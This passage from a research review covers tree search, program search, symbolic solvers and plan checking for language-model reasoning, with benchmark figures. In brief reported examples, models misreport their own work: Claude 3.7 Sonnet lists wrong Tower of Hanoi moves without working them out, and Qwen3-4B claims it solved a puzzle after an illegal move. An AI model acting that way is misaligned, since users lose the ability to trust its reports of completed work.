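| GSM8K, standard search | 56.0% | 56.7% | 53.6% |
| GSM8K, repaired search | 55.1% | 57.9% | 58.4% |
| 24 Game, tokens per problem | 200–2,000 | 2,000–4,000 | 4,000–6,000 |
| 24 Game, standard search | 74.4% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| 24 Game, repaired search | 71.6% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

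In the trees behind wrong answers, the standard search had put most of its visits into a few lines and neglected the others. Because the program favors the line with the most visits, a line that did well early tended to win even if a better one was available. More search made this worse.

The repair, called ReSCALE, uses *sequential halving* to choose each next line. With eight candidates and 24 simulations, it gives each candidate one simulation and discards the weaker half. It then gives each of the remaining four candidates two simulations, and each of the best two another four, before choosing the winner. It also adds random noise when it picks the initial candidates, so that it does not always start with the ones the model ranks highest. In a separate test on GSM8K, accuracy was 60.1% with the full method, 4.7 points lower without the halving, and 1.7 points lower without the noise.

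Ugadiarov and colleagues didn't retrain the language model or the scorer, which supports their view that the selection rule caused the decline. The decline is clearer on GSM8K than on the 24 Game, where the 1.4-point drop is only slightly larger than the variation between settings. The repaired search also gains little from extra computing. On GSM8K, it used more than twice as many tokens at the large budget as at the medium one but gained only half a point.

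Tree search beat a simpler method in which the same value network chose among 32 complete answers, which scored 53.4% on GSM8K and 54.1% on the 24 Game. The advantage is large only on the 24 Game. One likely reason is that an unfinished attempt there consists of a few remaining numbers, which a value network can learn to judge. The model tested, Llama2-7B, dates from 2023 and was not trained as a reasoning model, so the result gives little indication of how much tree search would help a current one.

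A network may also be able to learn what a search would choose without running the search. In *Language Models as Implicit Tree Search*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2025) trained a second language model to approximate the choices of an AlphaZero-like search. They report that it beat systems using MCTS on mathematics and planning.

### Search during training

AlphaZero's network learns from its own searches. Training moves the prior probability it gives each move toward the share of search visits that move received. Jang's interview notes explain that this is efficient because learning from wins alone means copying every move of a won game, good or bad, whereas the search provides a better choice at each position.

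DeepSeek tried to do the same with R1. It had the model mark its reasoning steps with tags, ran MCTS over the steps with a pre-trained value network, trained the model and the value network on the answers that the search found, and repeated the cycle. There were so many possible continuations that DeepSeek had to limit the number at each step, and the search then got stuck on mediocre lines of reasoning. DeepSeek also couldn't train the value network to judge small steps well enough for the cycle to keep improving. It concludes that MCTS can help a model answer if a good value network already exists, and says its failures don't prove that the method can't work. It reports no figures for the attempt. R1 became a strong reasoning model without tree search, which is good evidence that it didn't need tree search to reach that level.

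Search during training has since worked on much smaller models. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSearch*, started from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that earlier reinforcement learning had already improved. Their method works as follows:

1. The model tries each training problem four times, and the program keeps the ones that it solves less than a quarter of the time.
2. On those problems the program builds a tree of reasoning steps. To choose where to continue, it compares all the unfinished branches at once instead of starting from the top each time.
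3. When a branch reaches a final answer, the program checks it against the known one. A right answer counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, and steps near the end of the branch receive more of this value than early ones.
4. If no branch succeeds, the program uses the wrong attempt about which the model was most confident as a bad example.
5. A variant of GRPO, the algorithm used for R1, trains the model with a separate score for each step. The program saves right solutions so that it doesn't need to search for them again.

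Training with search raised the model's average score on six mathematics tests from 61.70% to 62.95% in 330 GPU-hours, with no search when the model answered. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 61.78% in about the same time and 62.02% after 1,883 GPU-hours, so search gave a slightly better result with less compute. But it helped only after considerable adjustment. Wu and colleagues' first version, with plain MCTS, scored 60.27%, worse than the model they started from. The gain is also small, amounting to about half a question on the 30-question 2024 AIME.

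*Tree Search Distillation for Language Models Using PPO* describes a small test that Ayush Tambde ran in March 2026 with Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, a game in which a player combines four given numbers to reach a target. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) found good solutions, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained the model on them. According to AI Paper Delta, a site that summarizes research posts, the trained model solved 11.3% of problems when answering without search, compared with 8.4% for a reinforcement learning method without a tree, 7.7% for training with best-of-N, and 3.1% for the starting model.

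Tambde had begun with GSM8K, where tree search and GRPO gave nearly the same result, and switched to Countdown because it needs more combinations. Tambde also noted that MCTS used more compute than GRPO to produce each training example, so some of its advantage may come from that. Tambde suggests that DeepSeek failed partly because it used an older selection rule, UCT, instead of PUCT. UCT has no prior, so the search tries every candidate at least once, even those to which the model assigns a very low probability. That seems like a plausible handicap for text, but DeepSeek-AI doesn't name the rule in its account of the failure.

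Searching harder for training examples can also be counterproductive. Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of one accepted and one rejected solution. With 16 attempts per problem, they collected 16,241 pairs, and the model averaged 20.7% on five mathematics tests. With two attempts, they collected 5,246 pairs, and it averaged 21.7%. Their own method also made two attempts. If both failed, it gave the model one of its wrong attempts and the right answer, asked it to repair the reasoning, and kept the repair only if the reasoning led to the answer by itself. This method averaged 22.2%. The differences are small, but sampling eight times as much did not improve the average.

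### Searching over programs

Search can evaluate candidates more reliably when they are programs, because a computer can run each one and measure the result. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works this way. The user supplies a starting program and a function that scores any program by running it. The system builds a prompt from some of the earlier programs in a database and their scores, and one of Google's Gemini models proposes changes. Ordinary code then runs the changed program and records its score, and the good programs go back into the database for later prompts.

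The best-known result is an algorithm AlphaEvolve found that multiplies two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than an algorithm from 1969. Google DeepMind tried the system on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution on about three quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. A person can confirm a result such as the 48 multiplications with algebra, so no wrong suggestion is accepted and f is zero in the formula for accepted answers. A model whose suggestions succeed once in 10,000 tries then has a 63% chance of at least one success after 10,000 tries. But the method works only where somebody can write the scoring function.

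The ARC-AGI puzzles fall in between. In each one, the solver sees two to six pairs of colored grids, before and after some change, and must work out the hidden rule and apply it to a new grid. A program can check exactly whether a proposed rule reproduces the example pairs, but sometimes more than one rule does. If the only blue shape in every example is also the largest shape, and it always turns red, then "blue shapes turn red" and "the largest shape turns red" both pass.

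*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, a solver for these puzzles that uses no neural network. It keeps a population of small programs, varies the better ones, and favors programs that are both short and accurate on the examples. Hand-written pattern detectors for ideas such as movement and counting guide its choices. It scored 13.33% on the public test of ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the puzzles. Each puzzle took about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and cost $0.000035.

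Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC, a neural system that won the 2025 ARC Prize contest. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), NVARC scored 24.03% by itself on the contest's private puzzles. The combination scored 31.53% on the contest site, Kaggle. The two figures may not come from identical tests, but the 7.5-point gain suggests that AlexNot solves some puzzles that NVARC doesn't. Case and Danger present it as a proof of concept and don't want the field to go back to purely symbolic AI.

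Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, describes replacing Python programs with English instructions in such a search. xAI's model Grok-4 writes 30 sets of instructions, and the system scores them on the example pairs. If none is perfect, the model revises the best five, then writes five more from a pool of the best so far, making at most 40 attempts in all. English can describe a rule that would be awkward to program, but a language model has to carry out the instructions, and it can make mistakes that a Python interpreter wouldn't.

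Leading models have since overtaken all of these systems. ARC Prize's *Results* page for November 2026 lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4%. The benchmark has several test sets, so these scores are only roughly comparable with AlexNot's, but the gap is far too large for differences between test sets to explain. Solving these puzzles therefore doesn't require a hand-built program search, though AlexNot remains extremely cheap for what it can do.

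The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra wrote the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for keeping track of them. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The rules and shorthand look a lot like what a programmer would have supplied to a symbolic system, but the model wrote them itself while playing.

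## Translating a problem into logic or code for a solver

Astra had to work out the rules of its games by playing them, but many problems, like the race puzzle, state their rules at the start. A language model can therefore translate the rules into logic or code and leave the search to a solver.

### How the pipeline works

Most systems of this kind go through the same steps:

1. The harness gives the model the problem, instructions for a formal language, and often a worked example.
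2. The model translates the problem. It names the unknowns, lists the values each can take, and writes a rule or constraint for each statement.
3. A solver runs the translation.
4. If the solver can't read the translation, the harness returns the error message and the model tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
5. When the solver finds a result, the harness or the model turns it into an answer to the original question.

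The method goes back to a few systems from 2022 and 2023. In program-aided language models (PAL), the model writes a Python program for a word problem and an interpreter does the arithmetic. In Logic-LM, the model writes the problem as logical rules or constraints, a solver works out the answer, and the model can use the solver's messages to correct its translation. In LINC, the model translates premises and a conclusion into first-order logic, and a theorem prover determines whether the conclusion is true, false or undetermined. LINC translates each problem several times and takes the majority answer.

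Logic-LM and LINC were well ahead of chain of thought when they appeared. On ProofWriter, a set of puzzles made of simple facts and rules, the reported gains with GPT-4 were 11.6 percentage points for Logic-LM and 26 for LINC (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026, *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models*).

A system with several solvers also has to pick one. In *SymbolLKG* (2026), a language model picked the solver that the designers intended for 86% of 500 problems. It picked correctly for all 200 ordering and assignment puzzles, but for only 53 of 100 problems that needed simple rule-following.

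### A three-house puzzle

Logic-grid puzzles, also called zebra puzzles, are a common test for these systems. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) includes this example in a prompt. Arnold, Peter and Eric live in houses 1 to 3, numbered from left to right. Each has a different lunch (spaghetti, grilled cheese or pizza) and a different favorite color (yellow, white or red). The translation uses nine unknowns, one for each name, lunch and color, and each takes a house number as its value.

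| Clue | Constraint |
|---|---|
| The people who like red and yellow are neighbors | abs(red − yellow) = 1 |
| The spaghetti eater likes yellow | spaghetti = yellow |
| The pizza eater and the person who likes red are neighbors | abs(pizza − red) = 1 |
| Peter lives directly to the left of the spaghetti eater | Peter = spaghetti − 1 |
| The spaghetti eater is Eric | spaghetti = Eric |

Here abs means the size of a difference, ignoring its sign. Three more constraints require that no two names, no two lunches and no two colors share a house.

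A solver can try values one at a time and back up when a constraint fails. Somebody lives to the left of the spaghetti eater, so spaghetti is in house 2 or 3. If it is in house 2, yellow is too, and red is in house 1 or 3. Pizza must be next to red, so it would also have to be in house 2, but the spaghetti is already there. So spaghetti is in house 3, which puts Eric and yellow in house 3, Peter and red in house 2, and Arnold and pizza in house 1. That leaves grilled cheese for house 2 and white for house 1.

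Three names can go into three houses in 3! = 6 ways, and so can the lunches and the colors, which makes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 arrangements. In general, H houses with F features have (H!)^F arrangements, because the choices for each feature multiply. He and Wang give the formula as H! × F, which would incorrectly yield 18 here. The largest puzzles in ZebraLogic, the usual benchmark, have six houses and six features, so they have about 1.4 × 10^17 arrangements.

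### Where a solver helped GPT-4o and where it hurt

He and Wang compared chain of thought with a solver on 1,000 ZebraLogic puzzles, three sets of school arithmetic problems, and EntailmentBank, a set of questions about whether a conclusion follows from known facts. Their main model was OpenAI's GPT-4o. It wrote its translations in Python, with libraries that solve constraints or equations, or in Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. It could retry up to ten times after a syntax error. In some tests the prompt also included an example that copied each sentence of a problem and wrote the matching constraint beneath it. These are GPT-4o's scores, in percent:

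| Task | Chain of thought | Prolog | Prolog with example | Python | Python with example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy grid puzzles | 77.9 | 64.6 | 96.8 | 69.7 | 96.4 |
| Hard grid puzzles | 8.9 | 15.0 | 44.0 | 26.5 | 62.1 |
| Arithmetic with large numbers | 69.1 | 71.3 | 78.0 | 75.7 | 72.6 |
| Arithmetic with the answer given and an input missing | 90.3 | 76.2 | 87.8 | 87.6 | 87.5 |

The solver helped most on the hard grid puzzles, where accuracy rose from 8.9% to 62.1%. Two thirds of that gain came from adding the example, which led GPT-4o to mostly restate the clues and leave the deductions to the solver. Without the example, GPT-4o tended to write programs that went through the solution step by step, so it was still doing part of the reasoning and often skipped steps.

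On ordinary school arithmetic, chain of thought scored 94.6%, and Python without an example scored 87.7%. On EntailmentBank, accuracy fell from 81.8% with chain of thought to 27.4% with the solver. But the only solver setup He and Wang tested on EntailmentBank was Prolog without an example, which was the weakest setup on both kinds of grid puzzle. The drop therefore probably overstates how much a solver hurts accuracy on such questions.

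Whether a solver helps depends on what makes a problem hard. A large grid puzzle states every fact needed to solve it but has a huge number of possible arrangements, which a solver can search systematically. Questions like those in EntailmentBank require little search but rely on facts that the text leaves out. For example, a question might ask whether a puddle will shrink after a day in the sun. To prove that it will, a theorem prover needs rules stating that a puddle is water, that sunshine heats water, that heated water evaporates, and that evaporation leaves less water behind. A model reasoning in words can use these facts without stating them, but if a translation omits any of them, the prover can't reach the conclusion.

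The solver's advantage on grid puzzles also had limits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which led the benchmark's public leaderboard at the time, used chain of thought to solve 62.5% of puzzles with three houses and three features, and 10% of those with four of each. GPT-4o with Python solved 87.5% and 75%, respectively. At six of each, Claude solved none and GPT-4o with Python solved only 12.5%. GPT-4o with Prolog solved 75% of puzzles with five houses and three features, but none with five houses and four features. Such a sudden drop suggests that the Prolog search ran out of time, rather than that all the translations became wrong at once.

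He and Wang published these results in December 2025, but they used GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024 and was not trained as a reasoning model. Their comparison shows what a solver added to that generation of models.

### What newer models do without a solver

*ZebraLogic* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, found that making models larger helped little once a puzzle had more than about a million arrangements. Even the very large Llama 3.1 405B could not stay accurate. Reasoning models have since done much better. LLM Stats' *ZebraLogic* leaderboard lists unaided scores of 97.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B Thinking and 95.5% for Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Thinking, both from 2025. GPT-4o scored 28.2% on the same puzzles using chain of thought and 71.7% using a solver.

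The best result with a solver is 97.9%, which Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026) reached in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* with Devstral Small 2, a model with 24 billion parameters. That is only 0.6 percentage points higher than Qwen3 VL scored without one, so a solver is no longer necessary for high accuracy on this benchmark.

Their solver handles *exact cover* problems, which require choosing from a list of options so that every item is covered exactly once. In the three-house puzzle, the clue about Peter would be an item with two options, "Peter 1, spaghetti 2" and "Peter 2, spaghetti 3". The solver picks one option for every clue and makes sure the choices agree. The language model calls a ready-made function for each clue, such as one for "directly left of", and names the people or things involved, rather than writing the options itself.

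Skaisgiris and colleagues also built 400 larger puzzles, with up to eight houses and ten features, or about 10^46 arrangements. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b solved 84.75% of them with the solver. Without it, the model reached the limit of about 30,000 tokens on every attempt before giving an answer. None of the models they tested solved more than 1.25% unaided. So models again do better with the solver on larger puzzles, at least at 20 to 30 billion parameters, the only sizes they tried on this set.

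Their comparisons on the original ZebraLogic puzzles are less informative because they limited each unaided answer to 4,096 tokens, which makes unaided reasoning models look much weaker than they are. Under that limit, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B scored 35.5% and the ordinary version 70.9%, most likely because the reasoning version ran out of tokens.

*Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of 200 very hard sudokus in April 2026. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 27 of 50, using about 51,000 tokens and one dollar per puzzle. It hit the output limit on 14 others. A conventional sudoku program solves any of these in a fraction of a second, and a sudoku needs little translation because it is already a grid of numbers with exact rules. For problems like this, a solver is far cheaper and still more reliable, although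 the gap in reliability narrowed considerably in six months.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern for chains of deduction. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek's reasoning model and GPT-5 on three established benchmarks whose problems need at most about five steps. Adding the solver changed each model's average score by less than one point and lowered it for two of the four. All four scored at least 96% on every benchmark without the solver, so there was little left to improve.

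They then generated longer problems, each asking whether a statement is true, false or undetermined given a list of facts and rules:

| Deduction steps needed | Chain of thought | With solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| 3–5 | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| 6–9 | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| 10–13 | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| 14–17 | 59.3% | 73.7% |

Wang and colleagues allowed one attempt per problem, with no retries or voting. They point out that the problems may favor the solver, because a program generated each one as formal logic before a language model put it into words. Even so, the solver method's accuracy fell by more than 20 points as the problems got longer. A theorem prover doesn't make more mistakes on longer proofs, so the extra errors must come mainly from the translations.

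### When the solver gets the wrong problem

The pipeline can detect some translation errors but not others. These are five ways a model might mistranslate the clue that Peter lives directly to the left of the spaghetti eater:

| Mistake | What the solver finds | Can the harness notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Peter = spaghetti − | A syntax error | Yes |
| Peter = spaghetti | No solution, since Eric eats the spaghetti | Yes |
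| The clue is missing | Four solutions | Yes, if the puzzle should have one |
| Peter < spaghetti | Two solutions | Yes, if the puzzle should have one |
| Peter = spaghetti + 1 | One solution, with Eric in house 1 | No |

The last error swaps left and right in one clue. The other clues mention only neighbors and shared houses, so the mirror image of the correct arrangement satisfies all of them. The solver finds exactly one complete, consistent answer, but it puts two of the three people in the wrong house.

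Returning error messages to the model fixes only errors that the solver can detect. In He and Wang's tests, GPT-4o writing Prolog without an example scored 49% on arithmetic with large numbers with one attempt and 71% with ten, because many of its programs had syntax errors. On medium-sized grid puzzles with an example, it scored 83% with either one attempt or ten. Its programs already ran, and running them again could not reveal the remaining errors.

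Skaisgiris and colleagues detect more errors by checking how many solutions the solver finds, since a grid puzzle has exactly one. The harness reports to the model that its constraints are too strict if there are no solutions, or too loose if there are several. It also checks that the number of function calls matches the number of clues. This feedback raised gpt-oss-20b's score on ZebraLogic from 69.4% to 84.7%, but left Devstral's at 97.9%. Checking the solution count requires knowing in advance how many solutions there should be. A school timetable may have thousands of valid solutions or none, so finding several or none would not show that the translation was wrong.

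In deduction problems, a translation error can look like a legitimate answer. Suppose a problem includes the rules that people who plant flowers help the community and that people who help the community are respected. If the model translates "help the community" as "helps_community" in one formula and "community_helper" in the other, the prover can't connect the rules and returns "undetermined". Wang and colleagues report that such inconsistent names became more common in longer problems. This may be why, at 14 to 17 steps, the solver pipeline was right on 98% of the statements that really were undetermined, but on only 58% of the true ones and 56% of the false ones.

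The solver's conventions can also change the answer. Some logic programs treat anything they can't prove as false, and others report it as unknown. In an example from Wang and colleagues, Bob is smart, smart people are green, and the question is whether Bob is white. Nothing says that a person can have only one color, so the expected answer is "unknown", but a program of the first kind would answer "no". Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning in words, also answered "no", because it assumed that a green person can't be white. Filling in unstated facts helps on EntailmentBank but led to the wrong answer here.

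One way to catch errors of meaning is to compare each constraint with the sentence it came from. In *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models*, Ramírez and Alvarez (2026) have the model quote the text behind every constraint. Ordinary code then compares the two and repairs a few common mistakes, such as two items in the wrong order, which would include the error about Peter. They tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 120 puzzles about ordering up to seven things. With a solver but no repairs, it got 27.5% right, slightly worse than the 31.7% it got by answering directly. Adding repairs, with the same prompt, raised its score to 93.3%. The answer was right 99% of the time when the final translation matched the puzzle completely, and always wrong otherwise.

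The repairs work because the sentences follow a few fixed patterns. Ramírez and Alvarez kept only puzzles that their own code could turn into constraints, and a solver using that code's output got all 120 right. These puzzles could therefore have been solved without a language model. Language models are most needed for text that such code can't translate, and repairs would be much harder to write for that text.

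Another approach, used by LINC, is to translate the problem several times and look for agreement. A solver can also compare two translations by looking for a case that satisfies only one of them. For "Peter = spaghetti − 1" and "Peter < spaghetti", it would find Peter in house 1 and the spaghetti in house 3, which shows that at least one translation is wrong. CLOVER, a 2024 system that also checks the meaning of its translations, reported a gain of 18.7 points over chain of thought on ProofWriter with GPT-4o.

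Voting fails when every translation contains the same misreading. *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen, 2026) describes a word problem about a man who has 40 cannolis, buys 60 more, and buys "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". The expected answer uses the original 40 cannolis, but two models used the new total of 100 on every attempt. These models were reasoning in words, but translations could contain the same misreading, and a vote would then select it. Because the sentence is ambiguous, the only reliable remedy is to ask its author what it means.

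A model trained to translate one style of puzzle can also do much worse on another. *The Bicameral Model* (2026) trained a pair of linked language models to formulate the constraints of grid puzzles. They solved 93.2% of new puzzles from the program that generated their training puzzles, but only 64.7% of those in ZebraLogic, which uses different formats and categories.

### Small models and cheap hardware

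A small model may be enough if it only has to translate the problem. In tests by He and Wang, CodeLlama with 13 billion parameters solved 35.2% of the ZebraLogic puzzles with Python and an example, slightly more than the 33.4% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved by chain of thought. In tests by Skaisgiris and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 84.9% with the solver and feedback, and 52.7% without them under the 4,096-token limit.

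But some small models translate problems badly. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models with 1 to 4 billion parameters often wrote formulas that the solver couldn't parse. Small versions of DeepSeek-R1 didn't follow the instructions and tried to solve the problems in words. Among somewhat larger models, the solver raised Qwen3-32B's scores on all three benchmarks by 2 to 10 points, but lowered Gemma3-27B's scores on two of them by 8 or 9 points. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, scored 98.8% on ProofWriter with chain of thought and only 45% with the solver. So adding a solver can make a model much less reliable if it reasons well in words but writes formal logic poorly.

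Ramírez and Alvarez also measured token use and running time, running everything on a laptop. They compared their method with *self-consistency*, in which the model answers five times and the most common answer is used. On 120 generated ordering puzzles, Qwen3-4B scored 98.3% with the solver and repairs, and 70% with self-consistency. The solver version used 550 tokens instead of 839 and took 8.3 seconds instead of 11.6. On the harder set of 120, the solver version scored 93.3% against 28.3% and was also faster, but it used 14% more tokens because the formal version of a puzzle is longer than a short answer.

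These gaps partly reflect the token limits that Ramírez and Alvarez set. They gave the model at least 1,024 tokens to write a translation, but only 128 for each answer without a solver, including any reasoning. Under that limit, the model almost never solved puzzles with seven items. A longer chain of thought would probably have narrowed the gap, but it would have used more tokens. The results also varied by model. On the harder set, Google's Gemma-3n-E4B scored 37.5% with the solver and 35% without it. On generated puzzles with rules about whole groups, such as every data task coming before every model task, Qwen3-4B did slightly better answering directly, and took less time. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning did poorly on those puzzles either way, getting only 4% right with the solver.

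Sadhu and colleagues went further and bypassed the language model for most questions. Their system runs on a Raspberry Pi 4B, a small, cheap computer without a graphics processor. It works as follows:

1. Code replaces each word or symbol of a question with one of 12 types, such as a number, an operator or a rule word like "if".
2. A small set of learned patterns uses the order of the types to classify the question as arithmetic, algebra, logic or a word problem.
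3. A calculator, an equation solver or a logic program answers the first three kinds, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini answers the word problems.

On 100 test questions, 25 of each kind, this system was right 98.3% of the time. The same model scored 72% when it wrote Python programs for every question. Most of the difference came from the logic questions, where the logic programs were always right and the Python programs were right 16% of the time. On word problems, the system scored 93% and the Python programs scored 88%.

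Sadhu and colleagues also report that their system was 8.8 times as fast as the Python method and 2.8 times as energy-efficient, but they measured this with a version that limited each word problem to 30 tokens. That version answered 12% of word problems and 78% of all questions correctly. The version that scored 98.3% allowed 512 tokens, used about 141 milliwatt-hours per question compared with 95 for the Python method, and took over two minutes on a typical word problem. In both versions, questions sent to the solvers took at most 11 milliseconds.

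This is good evidence that exact programs use fewer resources when questions arrive in a few known formats, but weaker evidence about translation, because the language model didn't translate anything. Hand-written code extracted the numbers, equations and logical rules, and the questions in each structured category came from generated datasets with regular wording. If a user phrased a logic problem in a way that this code couldn't read, the system would fall back on a short answer from the model.

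## Planning puzzles with and without an external plan checker

The systems in the previous section had a language model translate the problem and a solver find the answer. In another arrangement, the model proposes an answer and a program checks it. Researchers have tested this arrangement mostly on planning problems, where the answer is a sequence of actions.

### Checking a plan and finding one

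A planning problem consists of a starting situation, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the changes it makes. Suppose a truck is in London, a package is in Paris, and the goal is to get the package to London. Three kinds of action are available:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | A road connects the truck's city to the other city | The truck is in the other city |
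| Load | The truck and the package are in the same city | The package is in the truck |
| Unload | The package is in the truck | The package is in the truck's city |

A *plan checker* goes through a proposed plan one action at a time. If an action's preconditions hold, the checker applies its effects; otherwise, it rejects the plan. After the last action, it checks whether the goal has been met. Suppose a truck must deliver a package from Paris to London but starts in another city. If a model proposes "load, drive to London, unload", the checker rejects the first step because the truck is not in Paris. If the model then proposes "drive to Paris, load, drive to London", every step is legal, but the plan fails because the package is still in the truck. Adding "unload" at the end makes the plan valid.

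Finding a plan is much harder than checking one. In Blocks World, a standard test problem about rearranging stacks of blocks, ten blocks can be arranged in 58,941,091 ways. A *planner* has to find a sequence of moves through these arrangements to the goal, while a checker only follows the moves it is given.

Like any exact checker, a plan checker tests a plan only against the description it receives. If the description omits fuel, the checker will accept a plan in which a truck would run out of fuel on the way. Researchers usually write these descriptions in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), and VAL is a widely used checker for it.

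### Apple's four puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) tested how well reasoning models plan without a checker. It used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. Two of them, the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, appeared earlier in this report. In a third, River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

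| Puzzle | Fewest moves | Where accuracy fell to about zero |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, n disks | 2ⁿ − 1 | 8 or 9 disks (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checkers Jumping, n pieces of each color | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each color (24 moves) |
| River Crossing, n pairs | 11 for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World, n blocks | Grows roughly in line with n | By 30 blocks |

These sizes are approximate and varied by model. The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart V3, and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each had 25 attempts at every size. The limit was 64,000 tokens per attempt, except for o3-mini, for which the paper gives no limit. A program simulated each answer and recorded the first illegal move, but the models received no feedback from it.

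*BeyondBench* (2025) includes an example of an error this kind of simulator catches. Qwen3-4B, answering without extended reasoning, made 22 correct moves in a 7-disk Tower of Hanoi and then illegally put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It wrote another 40 moves, for a total of 63, and then stated that all the disks had reached the last peg. The puzzle needs at least 127 moves.

On the smallest puzzles in the Apple study, the non-reasoning models matched or beat the reasoning models. Reasoning helped at medium sizes, and both kinds of model failed at large ones. Near the point of failure, the reasoning models started writing shorter chains of thought, although they had tokens left. Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with 5 disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed the 11-move River Crossing puzzle, usually by about the fourth move. Adding an algorithm to the prompt didn't help in either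 of the two puzzles where Shojaee and colleagues tried it. They concluded that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

### Output limits

The first objection was that the models ran out of output tokens, or expected to. A move takes about 10 tokens to write, so the 1,023 moves for 10 disks take about 10,000 tokens and the 4,095 moves for 12 disks about 41,000. Thirteen disks need about 82,000, more than the models could write. In the most widely shared rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) at first assumed that models repeat the whole list of moves at every step. That would put the limit at about 7 disks, close to where the models failed. After readers pointed out that models don't do this, Lawsen revised the figure to 12 or 13 disks. The models therefore can't have failed at 8 or 9 disks because they reached the token limit.

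Lawsen then argued that models choose to stop early. Lawrence Chan, of the evaluation group METR, saw something like this when rerunning the test for the forum post *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. With 9 or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then listed wrong moves without working them out. This behavior would also explain why the chains of thought got shorter.

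Shojaee and colleagues replied that accuracy starts to fall at 7 or 8 disks, well within the limits, and that the first wrong move usually comes early, around move 100 of 1,023 for 10 disks. They also removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks. An early mistake is weak evidence if the model has already stopped tracking the disks, but Chan observed this only from 9 disks upward. Losing track therefore doesn't explain the errors at 7 and 8 disks, or those on the much shorter River Crossing and Checkers Jumping puzzles.

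### Unsolvable puzzles and misleading instructions

The original study also included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and, according to its text, a boat for three. These puzzles have no solution, so a model that recognized this would still have scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped these sizes. They explain in their revised paper that six or more pairs need a boat for four, which changes the nature of the puzzle, and that the models mostly failed starting at three pairs, a size that can be solved.

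The number of pairs is a poor measure of how hard a river-crossing puzzle is. With a boat for four, any number of pairs can cross if two pairs go over and one comes back each time. This may be why *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that models succeeded on solvable versions with more than 100 pairs. Three pairs with a boat for two, by contrast, need an irregular sequence of crossings.

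Chan also noticed that models did much better on the three-pair puzzle when it was called by its traditional names, "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals". Sometimes the final answer was right even though the chain of thought never reached it, which suggests the models had memorized the solution. This supports the Apple group's suspicion about memorization but contradicts their suggestion that solutions to this puzzle are scarce online.

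Lawsen made a similar point about Blocks World. The prompt asked for the shortest plan, but the simulator accepted any valid plan, which is much easier to find. The prompt printed in the revised paper doesn't ask for the shortest plan.

Another problem is that Shojaee and colleagues put different kinds of algorithms in their prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they supplied the standard method, which produces each move directly. For Checkers Jumping, they supplied a backtracking search, which tries possible moves and backs up when it gets stuck. Carrying out this search takes far more steps than writing the solution, so the lack of improvement on Checkers Jumping doesn't show that models can't follow a short procedure. When Pushkin and Abbé put the optimal strategy for this puzzle in the prompt instead, o4-mini got through 195 moves.

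### Letting the model write a program

Lawsen asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to write a program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Accuracy was very high, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise figure. The programs took fewer than 5,000 tokens, compared with about 330,000 for writing out all 32,767 moves.

Shojaee and colleagues answered that they wanted to measure reasoning, and compared a model using tools to a student using software in an integration exam. They also noted that programs for these puzzles probably appear in the training data, so writing one may need little more than recall. Marcus argues in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that success with code is "a huge win for neurosymbolic AI", because code is symbolic. Chan asked why anyone should judge the language model alone when products such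 as ChatGPT already include a code interpreter.

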